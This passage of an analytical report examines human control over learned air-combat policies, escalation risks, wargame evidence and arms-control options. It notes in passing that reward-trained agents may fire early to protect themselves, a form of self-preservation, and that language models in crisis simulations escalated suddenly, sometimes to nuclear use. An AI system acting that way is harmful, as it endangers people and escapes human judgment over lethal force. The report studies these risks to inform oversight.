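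Members of Congress have tried to influence the revision. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved rules in June that emphasise human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve. The bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which could do more for oversight than another general statement about human judgment.

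The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close a gap, because if software compiles the target list and a person then approves each shot from it, the most important choice may come before the stage that the current directive covers.

### Other governments and the Geneva talks

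Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits set in advance, so the requirement is about as flexible as the American phrase. Britain went further by declaring that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, whereas the US directive sets out a process for approving them.

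At the UN talks in 2018, China proposed a very narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The features it listed included that no human could intervene at any point in the task and that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. An uncrewed fighter with a working off switch would fall outside this definition even if it chose all its own targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a similar lack of agreement about the term in the American debate.

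On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to begin drafting international rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states will work on an "international instrument" over the next two years. They have not decided whether it will be a treaty or a declaration without legal force. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

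The decision is a modest step and does not restrict any aircraft now in testing. The talks take place under a UN weapons convention whose members work by consensus, so the states with the most advanced weapons can insist on a weak text. Even a non-binding text could be useful, though, if it defined human control precisely enough for outsiders to check compliance. For example, a rule requiring an operator to select each target would distinguish aircraft operated under the Air Force's stated policy for CCA from aircraft that choose their own targets within an area, while a rule requiring only "human control" probably would not.

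### Should a person decide on each shot?

Supporters of a human decision on each shot argue that a person can consider facts the policy does not observe. For example, an aircraft may match a bomber's profile but be on an airliner's route and schedule. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and no reward function described in the air-combat literature does this. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made the moral argument to NOTUS: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

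All aircraft that carry the same policy share its flaws, so they can all make the same error at once. Human operators who look at separate evidence are unlikely to do so, and the first to notice a problem can warn the others. This advantage disappears if the operators all rely on the same software's classification.

The objection that combat moves too fast for human approval is strong for guns but weak for long-range missiles. Nobody can approve individual bursts of gunfire in a head-on pass. At long range, a 15-second review brings the aircraft 9 kilometres closer to the enemy. In the earlier planning example, that would delay a safe launch at 70 kilometres until 61, and the aircraft would finish its turn at 55, inside the enemy's range of 60. The agent could avoid this by requesting approval 15 seconds earlier, at 79 kilometres, if its sensors had identified the target by then. The approval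 would then rest on slightly older information, so it should lapse if the track changes identity, leaves the permitted area or crosses a friendly aircraft's path.

Jamming is a harder problem. If an aircraft may fire only with approval, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the communications link. If it may fire without approval once the link fails, jamming removes human control, probably at a time when the aircraft's own sensors are also unreliable. The compromise would be to let it finish an attack that a person has already approved and otherwise only defend itself or leave. This gives up some victories, which an air force facing defeat may not accept. A peacetime promise of human control is weak evidence of which setting a commander would choose then.

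Supporters of human oversight underrate human error more often than any other objection. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An automated check that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude might have prevented the attack. So software should sometimes be able to stop a human's shot. This is compatible with requiring a human decision, because a design can require both to agree before a weapon is fired.

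Responsibility is often the last argument for keeping a person in charge. The Department of Defense's principles state that its personnel remain responsible for the use of AI, and the directive requires care from those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons. But an operator who has ten seconds to judge a red symbol while two other requests wait has little chance of preventing an error. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on human-machine systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system that other people designed.

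A criminal court may not find anyone guilty either, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. The state is still responsible for the acts of its armed forces, but that gives individual commanders little reason to be careful. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in *Small Wars Journal* (2026), also worries that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

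Responsibility would be more meaningful if people answered for the decisions they made. The operator would answer for approving a target on the evidence displayed, the commander for the limits set and the number of aircraft assigned to each operator, and the officials who approved the system for whether it had been tested under jamming and time pressure. Assigning responsibility this way requires a record of what each person saw, when they saw it, and how long they had to respond.

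## How learned policies could affect escalation

A local decision to fire can change the course of a wider crisis. In October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. Lin-Greenberg (2022) recounts in *Wargame of Drones* that President Kennedy told his advisers the United States should bomb the island's air-defence sites if more aircraft came under fire.

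Escalation can be vertical, when a state acts with more force, or horizontal, when the fighting spreads to new areas. A learned policy could contribute to either through its training reward, its errors, the way it flies or how people respond to it. No public record shows that a learned air-combat policy has started or widened a real conflict. The evidence comes from wargames, surveys and incidents in which people made the decisions, and some proposed mechanisms are supported only by argument.

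### The price of a wrongful shot

Suppose an agent is tracking an aircraft that is hostile with probability *p*. Shooting down a hostile aircraft is worth *V*, shooting down any other costs *C*, and holding fire is worth nothing either way. If every shot hits, firing pays when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, which means *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for a wrongful shot equals the reward for a correct one, and 0.99 if the penalty is 99 times the reward.

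A policy trained only for combat never learns which aircraft to leave alone, because its training fights contain none. In the Swiss system for team combat, the attack policy loses 0.1 points for each shot and receives between 1 and 10 for a kill. Firing therefore raises its expected reward once the chance of a kill exceeds a threshold between 1% and 10%, depending on the reward for that kill.

Designers can add neutral aircraft and a penalty *C* for wrongful shots, but they have to decide how large the penalty should be. Excessive caution may lead to the loss of many aircraft in a full-scale war, while one wrongful shot during a tense peace may start a war. A policy trained with a single value of *C* will be wrong in one of these situations. Designers would do better to train the policy with many values and let a commander set one before each mission, though the commander would still have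 to guess at the political consequences of a wrongful shot.

Meeting a threshold of 0.99 also takes more evidence than it may seem to. In the earlier example of a patrol that meets ten hostile aircraft among 1,000, only 48% of the aircraft that the agent flagged were hostile, too few to justify a shot even when *C* equals *V*. A second, independent check that also flags 90% of hostile aircraft and 1% of others would raise the probability to 98.8% for an aircraft that both flagged, still just short of 0.99. If nine in ten aircraft were hostile, as they might be in a war, a single flag would raise the probability to 99.9%. Software tuned to wartime proportions would therefore greatly overestimate the probability that an aircraft flagged on a peacetime patrol is hostile.

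Even a shot at the right aircraft may be a mistake. In November 2015, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. If a correct shot gains *V* but has a 10% chance of provoking retaliation that costs 20*V*, its expected value is

*V* − 0.1 × 20*V* = −*V*,

and no degree of certainty about the target makes it worth firing. None of the air-combat rewards described so far includes a term for retaliation. The omission is a fact about published research, but the claim that it would lead to a wrongful shot in service is an inference. It also assumes that commanders would let such a policy decide when to fire.

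### Mistaken identity in real encounters

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles towards ships and American forces. The next day, *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (i24NEWS, 2026) carried a report that blamed Iran. Iran's armed forces blamed American friendly fire, while a semi-official Iranian news agency credited Iranian air defences. On 6 December, the US military gave a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

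Someone targeted the wrong aircraft, and for two days the public had no reliable account of who had done it. If the United States had retaliated based on the first reports, it would have punished Iran for an American mistake. The preliminary finding does not give the cause of the error, so the incident is not evidence for or against automation. It does show that a modern air force can still misidentify one of its own fighters, and that confusion about who was responsible can last for days after the fight.

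A month earlier, NATO pilots over Lithuania had to decide whether to fire at a drone that had flown in from Belarus. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that they identified it near Kaunas but held fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to shoot it down and failed, and searchers found the remains of one missile in another district. Afterwards, officials did not know what type of drone it was. One suggested that it might have gone astray during a Ukrainian attack on Russia, so its route was weak evidence of who had sent it.

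A reward for kills alone would not have trained a policy to wait until the drone had left the city. A run-time monitor with a map of built-up areas could have enforced that delay.

### Manoeuvres that look like attacks

In a simulated dogfight, a policy usually earns the most reward by flying directly behind the other aircraft and pointing its nose at it. A peacetime interceptor normally flies up beside an unknown aircraft, where the other crew can see it. A policy that had learned only to fight might settle into the firing position instead, and the crew in front could not tell whether it had permission to shoot.

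Long-range flying can be just as ambiguous. In the planning example with the optimistic missile range, an agent fires at 70 kilometres and turns away. An aircraft that turns back at that distance because it is low on fuel flies the same path. Suppose an opponent initially sees a 5% chance that the aircraft will launch, and expects a turn after 90% of launches but in only 10% of other cases. After the turn, the estimated chance that a missile is in the air is

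(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.

The opponent then has perhaps half a minute to decide whether to shoot back.

Close flying has caused serious incidents between human pilots. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. An agent that learned in a simulator with no penalty for near misses, as Heron's did in the AlphaDogfight Trials, would be dangerous in such an encounter.

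A little indirect evidence suggests that pilots might find it hard to judge a learned policy's intentions from how it flies. In the Swedish pilot-training study, agents turned far more often than people did because nothing in their reward discouraged it. For now, this mechanism rests on argument, and to test it researchers would need to show experienced pilots recordings of learned and human flying and ask which aircraft looked about to attack.

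### When two automated systems meet

The argument about automated systems that react to each other borrows from a simple model of arms races. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is *k* times as forceful. After ten moves, the force has changed by a factor of *k*¹⁰:

with *k* = 0.8, it falls to 0.11 of its original level

with *k* = 1.2, it rises to 6.2 times its original level.

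The speed of the exchange affects how soon the force rises or falls, but not which of the two happens. Officials have ten days to notice the pattern and stop it at one move a day, but less than two minutes at one move every ten seconds.

Air-combat training does little to reward a policy for keeping *k* below 1. In a simulated duel, almost anything that helps one side hurts the other, and if both sides leave, the result is at best a draw. In a real crisis, however, both governments may prefer a mutual withdrawal to a fight. Training on duels does not reward a policy for signalling that it is backing off, or for responding when its opponent does. Self-play does not correct this, and two rival states' policies would probably first interact during the crisis.

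The best-known attempt to explore the problem is a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves in December 2020. The most important were these:

1. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
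2. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, during which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
3. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
4. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory.

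One of RAND's findings is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In this account of the moves, however, speed is less prominent than confusion and the presence of uncrewed targets. The American side could not interpret a blockade that a machine had proposed, and China may have seen attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk. Yuna Huh Wong, the study's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". The game shows that informed people can escalate in this way, but not how likely they are to do so, since another group might have ignored the destroyer and stopped there.

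RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but China kept the initiative and chose when to escalate. A government that drew its lessons from this game might therefore choose the second arrangement, despite its higher risk of escalation.

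### Time for leaders

Two aircraft 70 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second meet in under two minutes, which is too little time for a head of government to take part in the decision to fire. Leaders decide how to respond afterwards. Kennedy was able to wait after the United States lost an aircraft over Cuba, but he could not have done so under a standing order for automatic retaliation.

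A military would feel pressure to respond quickly if it feared that the enemy's automated forces could destroy its own during any delay. A policy that flies one aircraft does not create that pressure. The fear depends on how many automated forces exist and what they can reach. These are properties of whole armed forces, so tests of an air-combat agent cannot measure them.

Uncertainty about a rival's AI may add to the pressure. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes wargames in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a nuclear-armed state. A rival attacked their ally, following a fixed script. The organisers gave some players, chosen at random, an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The others knew that the rival had AI but not how it used it.

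In the third round, after widespread conventional strikes, the players without the estimate chose a stronger conventional response than those with it. The groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their first responses were, which parts of the rival's military network they attacked, or how they judged the risk of nuclear war.

That result may be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is

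1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

The games also tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not of fighting it. Still, random assignment makes them better evidence than a game played only once, and they do not support the claim that AI is escalatory in itself. Some players worried that an automated warning system would misread extra reconnaissance flights as preparation for an attack, but they recommended the flights anyway because they wanted the information.

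### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The best evidence on uncrewed aircraft is about what happens after one is lost. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to a shootdown. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over an allied country. Four teams read that the aircraft was an uncrewed Predator, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

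None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, but all three other teams did. The drone teams chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and some members joked about the loss. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, the teams did not treat the loss as trivial, and several members argued that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

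Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven would have proposed strikes regardless of what they had lost, the probability that they would be exactly the three that lost crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also gave 158 US military officers a similar scenario and asked them to choose from a scale of five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

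Real incidents mostly fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in 2015, a month before Turkey shot down the Russian jet. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". After a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and the drone was lost, the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. These comparisons are less controlled than the wargames because the incidents differed in more than whether anyone was aboard.

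Drones may produce more incidents because states are more willing to risk them and opponents are more willing to shoot at them. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70% of those questioned in a 2016 CNAS survey were willing to deploy drones in contested territory. According to MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO only intercepted them. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, cites a survey from Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book in which officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Iranian Shahed 129 than an equally threatening crewed Su-25.

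The two effects can cancel out. In the table, the fivefold ratio comes from that survey and the other numbers are invented.

| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shot down | 2% (20) | 10% (100) |
| Losses that lead to retaliatory strikes | 50% | 10% |
| Retaliatory strikes | 10 | 10 |

If the government also flew twice as many missions because no crew was at risk, retaliatory strikes would double to 20. A lower retaliation rate would reverse the result. The wargames cannot settle this, because none of the four teams launched a strike, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 53%. PRIO's review raises a similar objection, that the book uses evidence about individual incidents to give advice about whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg accepts part of this objection. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk about the book, reports the argument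 that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

The drones in these studies were also remotely piloted, and the one in the wargames was unarmed and fairly cheap. A more important difference is that an armed aircraft under a learned policy can kill people on the other side. Lin-Greenberg measured how officers react to losing a machine, so the finding gives no reason to expect restraint from a government whose pilot was killed by one.

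Uncrewed aircraft may also be less effective at preventing conflict. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that players in another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames sometimes chose a crewed bomber over an uncrewed one because sending a crew showed "skin in the game", and that many teams asked to send both. RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better.

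### Whether machines hold fire better than pilots

Defenders of automation argue that a machine does not panic or fire to save itself. The firing threshold shows why the second point could matter. Let *L* be the expected loss from holding fire when the other aircraft is hostile. Firing then pays when

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *L* + *C*).

Suppose again that the harm from a wrongful shot is 99 times the benefit of a correct one. If the agent risks only a machine worth *V*, the threshold is 98%. If a crew values its own survival as much as avoiding a wrongful shot, so that *L* equals *C*, the threshold falls to 50%. An uncrewed aircraft can wait for more evidence in situations where a crew that waited may be killed before receiving it.

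But this advantage exists only if designers build it in. Most published agents lose reward when an opponent shoots them down, and the penalty is often as large as the reward for a kill. The Swiss commander policy, for example, earns at most 5 for a kill and loses 5 for a lost aircraft. Such a policy learns to fire early if that keeps its aircraft alive, which to the other side amounts to self-preservation. Reducing the penalty would make the policy slower to fire, but it would also lose more aircraft, and an air force might object to the cost.

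The claim about panic is harder to assess. Stress probably contributed to the *Vincennes* crew's belief that a climbing airliner was descending. A neural network has no stress response, but it extrapolates in unfamiliar situations and can be just as wrong. A fair test would put crews and policies through the same ambiguous encounters and count how often each fired at the wrong aircraft. Without such a test, the case for calmer machines and most of the case against them rest on argument rather than evidence.

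### Crisis games with language models

Researchers have tested language models, a different kind of AI, in simulated political crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had them play eight nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models in that study were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear. Those models are now several generations old. Newer work includes *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), on simulated nuclear crises, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which gives nine models the same crisis in different languages to test whether wording alone changes their choice.

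Studies of escalation by language models are weak evidence about flight policies. A language model learns mainly from text, including accounts of past wars, and its choices can depend on how a question is phrased. A flight policy has no input for a diplomatic protest and no action for negotiating, so a tendency to escalate in one system is no evidence of the same tendency in the other. The studies are more relevant to software that advises commanders or political leaders.

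### Limits, communication and agreed conduct

Engagement limits are the most practical remedy because a state can adopt them without other states' agreement. A run-time monitor could block shots outside a marked area, enforce a minimum distance from other aircraft, and stop the agent from keeping its nose pointed at an aircraft it has no permission to attack. These limits work well against provocative flying but do not prevent mistaken identity.

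Limits on a learned policy also create a military disadvantage. An opponent who knows that an aircraft must keep its distance can push it out of an area by flying towards it. Commanders would therefore want to relax the limits in a war, and doing so could cause alarm. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. When Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous in the game, China only watched, but a more nervous government might have reacted.

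Direct communication between militaries is too slow to stop a two-minute fight, but it is useful for announcing exercises beforehand and explaining accidents afterwards. Those explanations can be limited. After the Hormuz incident, the United States took two days to publish a preliminary finding, and Iranian sources contradicted each other. A call on the first day could still have conveyed that the cause was unknown, which is useful to a leader considering retaliation. Software errors complicate matters because they are a convenient excuse, and when a government says its aircraft malfunctioned, the other side will have little means of checking whether that is true.

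CSIS recommends that, before a crisis, rivals discuss how they use AI in military decisions, including through unofficial talks. Players who lacked information about their rival's AI responded more strongly, which supports this recommendation, but only weakly for the reasons above. States also have good reasons to keep such capabilities secret.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships and aircraft would approach each other with caution at sea and would not simulate attacks. The United States and China adopted comparable rules in 2014 and extended them to encounters between aircraft in 2015. These rules assume that a person controls each ship or aircraft. A pilot who intercepts an unknown aircraft can call it by radio or rock the wings as a signal to follow. If an uncrewed aircraft does not respond, the pilot may take that as a sign of hostility.

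An agreement for uncrewed aircraft could require them to answer such signals, stay out of firing positions in peacetime, and use a standard manoeuvre that means "I am leaving". It should regulate behaviour rather than software, because the other side's radar can record how close an aircraft came and where it pointed. Testers on the X-62A sometimes loaded a new agent after take-off, so an inspection of the code could be out of date within the hour. No one has tested whether such rules would restrain learned policies in a crisis.

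RAND recommends that planners evaluate new systems' potential for escalation before fielding them. Developers of a flight policy could start in existing simulators by adding airliners, lost drones and fighters that approach without attacking. They could then count how often the policy fires at these aircraft, and how often experienced pilots who watch the recordings say they would have fired at the policy's aircraft.
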